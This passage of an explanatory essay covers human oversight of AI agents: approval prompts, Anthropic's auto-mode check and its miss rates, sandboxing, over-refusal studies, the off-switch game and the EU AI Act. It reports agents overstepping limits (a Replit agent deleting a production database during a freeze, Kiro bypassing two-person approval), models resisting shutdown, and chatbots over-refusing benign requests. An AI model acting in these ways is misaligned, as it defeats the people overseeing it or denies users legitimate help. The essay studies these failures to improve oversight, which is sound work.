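|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description of the action** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| **The exact details of the action** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| **The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
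| **The same information, organised around the consequence** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last display showed the user's original restriction next to a statement that the attachment contained material from individual invoice records. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it differently was uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

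With the simplest display, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study. They had only 12 decisions to make and nothing else to do. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. The cry-wolf experiments suggest that people would pay less attention if unsafe requests were rare, as they probably are in everyday use.

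Better prompts also take longer to read. The last display added about 17 seconds to the median decision, or about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. A developer might accept that delay for a few important actions each day, but would be tempted to turn off a system that added it to every command.

### When developers step in

People who approve prompts without reading them may still supervise the agent in other ways. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, which was not a significant difference. Developers who review code carefully evidently do not always review commands carefully, even though a command can delete data or expose a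 password without leaving a trace in the code.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were not more careful either. Of these, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the difference remained. The survey cannot show cause and effect, but it gives little reason to expect warnings about incidents to be enough.

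Developers most often said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. People seem more inclined to object when an agent departs from what they want than when it proposes a technically dangerous step, which fits the high rejection rate for plans.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions that developers agreed to share, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so people had to notice most misunderstandings themselves.

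Experienced users of AI agents seem to rely more on interrupting the agent than on approving its actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 study by Anthropic of its users. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. The experienced users may have learned when to step in, or they may have given the agent harder tasks, on which it made more mistakes.

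Interrupting an agent works well when it spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but not when it causes irreversible damage in a second. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents involving AI agents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's production database, although its founder had ordered a freeze on changes. The founder learned of the deletion after it was complete, too late to interrupt it.

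It can also be unclear what a person means by approving or refusing something. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. A developer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may object to deleting that folder, or to deleting anything at all. If the agent wrongly assumes the first, it may ask to delete a different folder, and the developer has to refuse again.

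Letting people write general rules in advance is one remedy, but it has not always worked. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either individual prompts or an automated reviewer did. Most of the overreaching actions that took place were ones a person had explicitly approved at a prompt.

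### What replaced the prompts

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in "auto mode", unless the user has chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions that could do real damage, instead of people having to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the design. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without review, partly because people can inspect and reverse the edits later. Most other actions go through the check, which is based on what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. The check excludes the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence it.

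What happens after a block depends on how often the check has intervened and on the kind of action:

1. The blocked action usually goes back to the agent with a reason. The agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission.
2. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to asking the person for approval. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the session ends.
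3. The check never approves certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A person who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

An agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A check blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do. The user had to decide on one unusual action, without first approving a long series of ordinary ones.

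A person can get around the strictest blocks by running the command themselves or by leaving auto mode. Running the command overrides the check once and leaves it on for everything else, while leaving auto mode also removes it for later actions until the person switches back. Leaving auto mode therefore has the same drawback as the valve at Wootton Bassett, although someone who switches to manual approval gets prompts instead.

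### How often the new check is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A quick filter picks out suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. The check blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
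|---|---|---|
| **Quick filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

Requiring agreement greatly reduced false activations but increased misses, as with the two probes on the Trident's stick pusher. There were only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are overreaching. At the March rates, the check would block about 40 harmless actions and eight of the ten overreaching ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistaken. A person who had to handle all 48 might soon stop trusting the blocks. But most blocks go back to the agent, which usually has to make one more attempt after a mistaken one. This is a major advantage over prompts, which would require the person to judge thousands of actions to find the same ten.

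The remaining misses are harder to prevent. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history. Asking the user is most likely to help in these cases, because the user knows what they meant, but it is hard to make the check detect when its own judgement is uncertain.

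Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. It said the mode does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review those changes themselves. The tester study suggests that few people review carefully when prompts are frequent, but it did not test experts making a few important decisions about their own systems.

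### Limiting what an agent can reach

Designers can also reduce the need for approval by restricting what an agent can do. A sandbox gives the agent access only to certain files and network connections. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. But someone has to set the boundaries correctly and change them whenever the agent needs access to something new.

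*Options, Not Clicks* tested a permission prompt in which "Always Allow" applied only within a stated limit, such as one project folder or email addresses at one company. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, where "Always Allow" would have given the agent unrestricted use of the tool. People could therefore avoid repeated questions without giving up protection outside that limit, although a study of 16 people is too small to show how well this works in daily use.

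An approval step protects a system only if the agent cannot act without it. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was supposed to fix a bug but took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Company procedure required two people to approve changes to live systems, but the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the approval.

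## Which lessons carry over to learned AI systems

Designers of learned AI systems have much less evidence to work from than was available for the Trident's stick pusher. The pusher responded only to the angle of the airflow at its two probes. BEA's records showed when it had operated and whether it should have, and crews can test a pusher on the ground before they fly.

| | Stick pusher | Learned AI system |
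|---|---|---|
| **What sets it off** | One measurement passing a set value | Patterns from training that nobody can list in full |
| **Fault history** | Years of records for the same design | Test results for one version, on examples somebody chose |
| **What an error looks like** | An unexpected push on the column | Often the same as a correct answer |
| **When it changes** | When engineers modify it | With each new version |

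Developers build AI agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it could fail. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing agents on long tasks costs much more than testing single answers. The remaining errors are hard to spot, and some users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The crew at Staines misread a device with one trigger, so people supervising a system with no known list of triggers are unlikely to do better.

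A new version can also behave worse than the old one. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often language models wrongly refused simple tasks, such as judging whether a text was offensive, after a prompt gave them a persona. On that task, the earliest versions of Google's Gemma rarely refused, but a mid-sized Gemma 2 model refused 13% of the time. Qwen improved, with refusals falling from 17% in one early model to about 2% in the next generation.

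### Rules that still hold

Rules about how an override works carry over best, because they don't depend on knowing why the system went wrong. A person should be able to cancel one action without switching off protection against other actions. An override should end when the reason for it ends, and everyone affected should be able to see that a protection is off.

Learned systems also allow finer overrides than a lever does. Herrmann distinguishes pausing a system, taking over temporarily, correcting a single decision, and changing a threshold for one case. Herrmann adds that intervention should be an exception. If users have to step in routinely, the organisation should replace or reconfigure the system.

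The rule against relying on warnings also applies to learned systems. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that designers use the least assertive technology that will do the job and make important signals easy to tell apart. An agent that shows the same confirmation box before listing files as before deleting them doesn't follow the second recommendation.

### Rules that need new evidence

How hard an override should be depends on how often the system is wrong, and a learned system's measured error rate may be out of date after its next update. A hospital might reasonably make an alert harder to override because 95% of its activations were genuine. If a new model replaces the old one, the hospital should make overriding easy again until it has measured the new error rate.

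Requiring two detectors to agree helps only if they rarely fail together. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text and so make the same mistakes. Designers would have to measure how often both are wrong at once.

Explanations from learned systems are also less dependable. At Staines, a message that the droops were retracted would have come from a sensor on the aircraft. A language model's explanation of its actions is just more output from the same model, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. It is safer to show facts that a person can check, such as the user's original instruction.

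Pilots can practise handling known failures in a simulator, but users of a learned system need some way to discover unknown ones. In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator receives an alert that a pump is about to fail, gets a spare ready, and then ignores the alert to see whether it was right. Deliberate overrides like this build up a fault history at little risk, provided a failure would be cheap.

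In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) argue for a more restrictive rule. Designers should not automate a task until the system can do all of it with perfect reliability, because people are poor at supervising a system that almost never fails. Until then, designers should use the same technology to inform people. For example, the sensors in adaptive cruise control could be used to show drivers how fast they are closing on the car ahead, while the drivers control the speed themselves.

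Requiring proof of perfect reliability is good advice for a car that gives its driver two seconds to notice a mistake. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly all learned systems, since nobody can demonstrate perfect reliability without knowing what failures to test for. It is also less necessary where mistakes are reversible. For example, a coding agent can work on a copy of a project, and a person can inspect the result before using it. Young and Stanton themselves acknowledge models in which cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

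### A stop button and a safety switch

The difference between stopping a machine and removing its protection matters even more for AI agents. Stopping an agent without good reason usually wastes a little time. Because an agent's errors are hard to recognise, people will often have only a suspicion to act on, so stopping should take one press, without requiring a reason or confirmation. It should also keep the work done so far, because people will hesitate to press a button that throws away three hours of progress.

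Switching off the check that reviews an agent's actions leaves every later action unprotected. Switching it off should therefore take more effort than stopping the agent, apply only to a limited area such as one project, and expire automatically. An interface that puts "stop the agent" and "stop asking me" side by side, with one click for each, makes two very different decisions equally easy.

Stopping an agent can cause harm. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. The designer can reduce this risk by dividing the work into steps that either finish or undo themselves. If an agent controls a process that has to keep running, such as a chemical plant, the stop button has to hand control to something or someone else, just as switching off an autopilot hands control to the pilot.

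The control also has to work without the agent's cooperation. A button that only sends the agent a message to stop depends on the system that may be malfunctioning.

### When chatbots refuse harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses to help with something dangerous acts as a protection system, and a refusal of a harmless request is a spurious activation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about ending a computer program. Safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse similar but harmless ones more often, much as lowering an alarm's threshold produces more false alarms.

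Current models refuse few of the prompts in older tests, but they still make mistakes on harder ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used harmless prompts that look harmful. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore have left almost three-quarters of these errors in place.

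Specialists can fare much worse. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 benign biology prompts to several models, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Under one alternative framing, Sonnet's rate rose to 61.7%. A researcher with similar questions would have found Opus 4.7 almost useless for answering them. However, twelve prompts are too few to represent biology as a whole, and later models may behave differently.

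These tests use prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so they don't measure what share of refusals in everyday use are wrong. As with alarms, that share depends on how rare the danger is. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a chatbot that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones is right in only 16% of its refusals.

A user whose request is wrongly refused can reword it, explain why it is legitimate, try another model or give up. Refusal rates alone don't show how many people do each. Some evidence suggests that explaining can make refusal more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt stated a legal authority for the request. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which explicit authorisation increased refusals. Explaining, the most natural way to override a refusal, may therefore strengthen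 it, just as pulling on the Saab 2000's control column made its autopilot trim further in the opposite direction.

A provider could verify a laboratory once and relax the filter for its staff, much as a hospital might have a quick route for recognised exceptions. Accepting every user's explanation would not solve the problem, since anyone can claim to be a judge or a biologist. The provider should also look at what people do in the minutes after a refusal, because someone who moves to a model with fewer safeguards loses protection on later requests too.

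### The off-switch game

An AI agent pursuing a goal might try to keep people from switching it off, which designers of stick pushers never had to consider. The agent usually cannot reach its goal once it is off. In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a rational machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

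In the game, a robot is considering an action. It wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure whether the action would be good for them. The robot has three choices:

- It acts at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene.
- It proposes the action and waits. The person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It switches itself off, which has a value of zero.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A perfect judge would allow it only when it is worth +10.

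| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act alone** | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| **Defer to a perfect judge** | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gains 4 by deferring, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

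Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the expected value of deferring is:

**0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e***

Deferring has a value of 2, the same as acting alone, when the person's error rate *e* is 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal gains and losses, the robot should therefore defer as long as the person errs less often than the robot would.

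A robot that is 99% sure its action is right should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is a better judge of what to do than the toddler, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But this reasoning is dangerous if the robot's confidence is mistaken, because an overconfident robot will reject corrections it should accept.

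Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this, because it would then have little information about which actions were worth proposing. The loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

### What the game assumes

The figure of 40% depends on several assumptions, and changing them can make deferring look much worse.

People may be more prone to allowing bad actions than to blocking good ones. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the person in the example stopped bad actions at that rate and allowed every good one, deferring would be worth 2.5, barely more than acting alone. If they also blocked more than about 9% of good actions, the robot would do better acting alone.

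The harm may be greater than the benefit. If a bad action is worth −100, acting alone has an expected value of −34, so a robot without a supervisor should switch itself off. Deferring to a person is then better than doing nothing only if the person errs in fewer than 13% of cases.

If each question also wastes time worth 1 point, the break-even error rate in the original example drops from 40% to 30%.

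Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with a formula in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The crews at Staines and near Buffalo made fatal mistakes even though their own lives were at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both this formula and the assumption that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of belief and error and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. That makes the theory more general, but applying it still requires measuring how people err.

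The person in the game also knows whether the action is good. A developer who approves a script without knowing what is in it lacks that knowledge, so the decision gives the robot little information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines the case in which the person and the robot observe different things. In the original game, the person is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, then use that source to decide for itself.

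The most serious limitation is that the robot's goal in the game is to do what is best for the person. Training may give a real system a different goal, and uncertainty about the person's wishes would then give it no reason to defer. The game is a good argument for building systems that take into account that they may be wrong, but it doesn't justify giving them the ability to disable their own off switch.

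### Should a machine always obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from the orders they give. A robot that obeys every order is safe in one respect, because it never overrules the person, but it also carries out the person's mistakes. A robot that understood the person's preferences perfectly could do better by declining some orders.

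Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model of a person's preferences leaves out a feature that matters to them. Suppose an assistant books flights by weighing price against travel time. Its user orders a slower, more expensive flight because it avoids an airport where wheelchair assistance is poor. No weighting of price and time can explain the order, so the assistant may treat it as a mistake and book something else.

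Irrelevant extra features have the opposite effect. If the assistant also considered the airline's logo, it could make sense of an odd order in more ways and would obey more often. In the researchers' analysis, such a robot still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore suggest giving robots a more complex model of what people may want, so that any errors lean toward obedience.

They also propose checking how the robot responds to its first order. A robot that looks for the preferences that best explain its orders should almost always obey the first one, because it has no other evidence yet to weigh against it. If it calculates that it should disobey that order, it is probably missing something and should obey.

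Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey. For now, machines have a much stronger reason to obey an order to stop than an order to act, because stopping by mistake usually does little harm. A sensible agent would stop whenever its user told it to, but ask for confirmation if told to delete the company's database.

### What EU law will require

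The EU's AI Act applies some of these older design rules to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems used in recruitment and some built into products such as medical devices. *Article 9* of the Act requires providers to evaluate the risks from both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and to keep reviewing them throughout the system's life. Providers must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for risks they cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. This order is close to ISO's for machinery.

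Providers must also test a system before selling it, against metrics and probability thresholds they have set in advance. This suits learned systems, which designers can describe only by how often they fail. However, *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that addressing foreseeable misuse should not require specific additional training of the system and only encourages providers to consider it, so they may rely on filters, interfaces or limits on use instead.

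The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing.

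Drivers must be able to override lane keeping with no more than 50 newtons of force, but Article 14 sets no comparable limit. A form with ten boxes might technically let a recruiter reverse a rejection, but few recruiters would fill it in for each doubtful case. However, the duties must be proportionate to the risk, which gives regulators some room to object.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

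- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

A provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it under the old rules until the provider significantly changes the design. This exemption is harder to apply to a learned system than to a machine, because retraining may change how the system behaves without changing its purpose, interface or structure. Providers and regulators may disagree about whether that is a change of design.

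Since 2 December 2026, one rule on foreseeable misuse has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if they can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to do it and lack reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must account for predictable workarounds that need no significant technical modification.

### Can required oversight make matters worse?

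Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. Agencies and vendors gain a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong they can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. Tesla's argument that the driver is responsible has much the same effect.

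Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

People do sometimes catch errors. The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County did, but they had their own information and had learned the job without the risk score. Their success shows that oversight can work under good conditions, which many of the policies Green criticises do not guarantee.

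According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), Sterz and colleagues hold that human overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired recruiter with an override button has the power to intervene but may have none of the other three.

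Faas and colleagues show how hard it can be to meet them all. They asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of each approach, so they don't show which caught the most errors.

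Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, suggest rotating overseers, training them to notice fatigue and preserving their skill at the underlying task. These measures are reasonable, but an agency that adopts an algorithm to save staff time may be reluctant to pay for them.

Another reply is that institutional review cannot replace a person with the power to reverse plainly wrong decisions. A committee approves a system before seeing how it decides most cases, and the next version may behave differently. Green's proposal allows this kind of human oversight if evidence supports it.

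Green's demand for evidence is therefore the part most worth adopting. Article 14 requires providers to enable people to override a system, but it is harder to show that people will override it when it matters. An agency could test this by mixing known errors into the ordinary workload and counting how many the overseers catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly reverse. It would need to repeat the test after each new version and keep the planted errors rare enough that overseers don't start looking for them.
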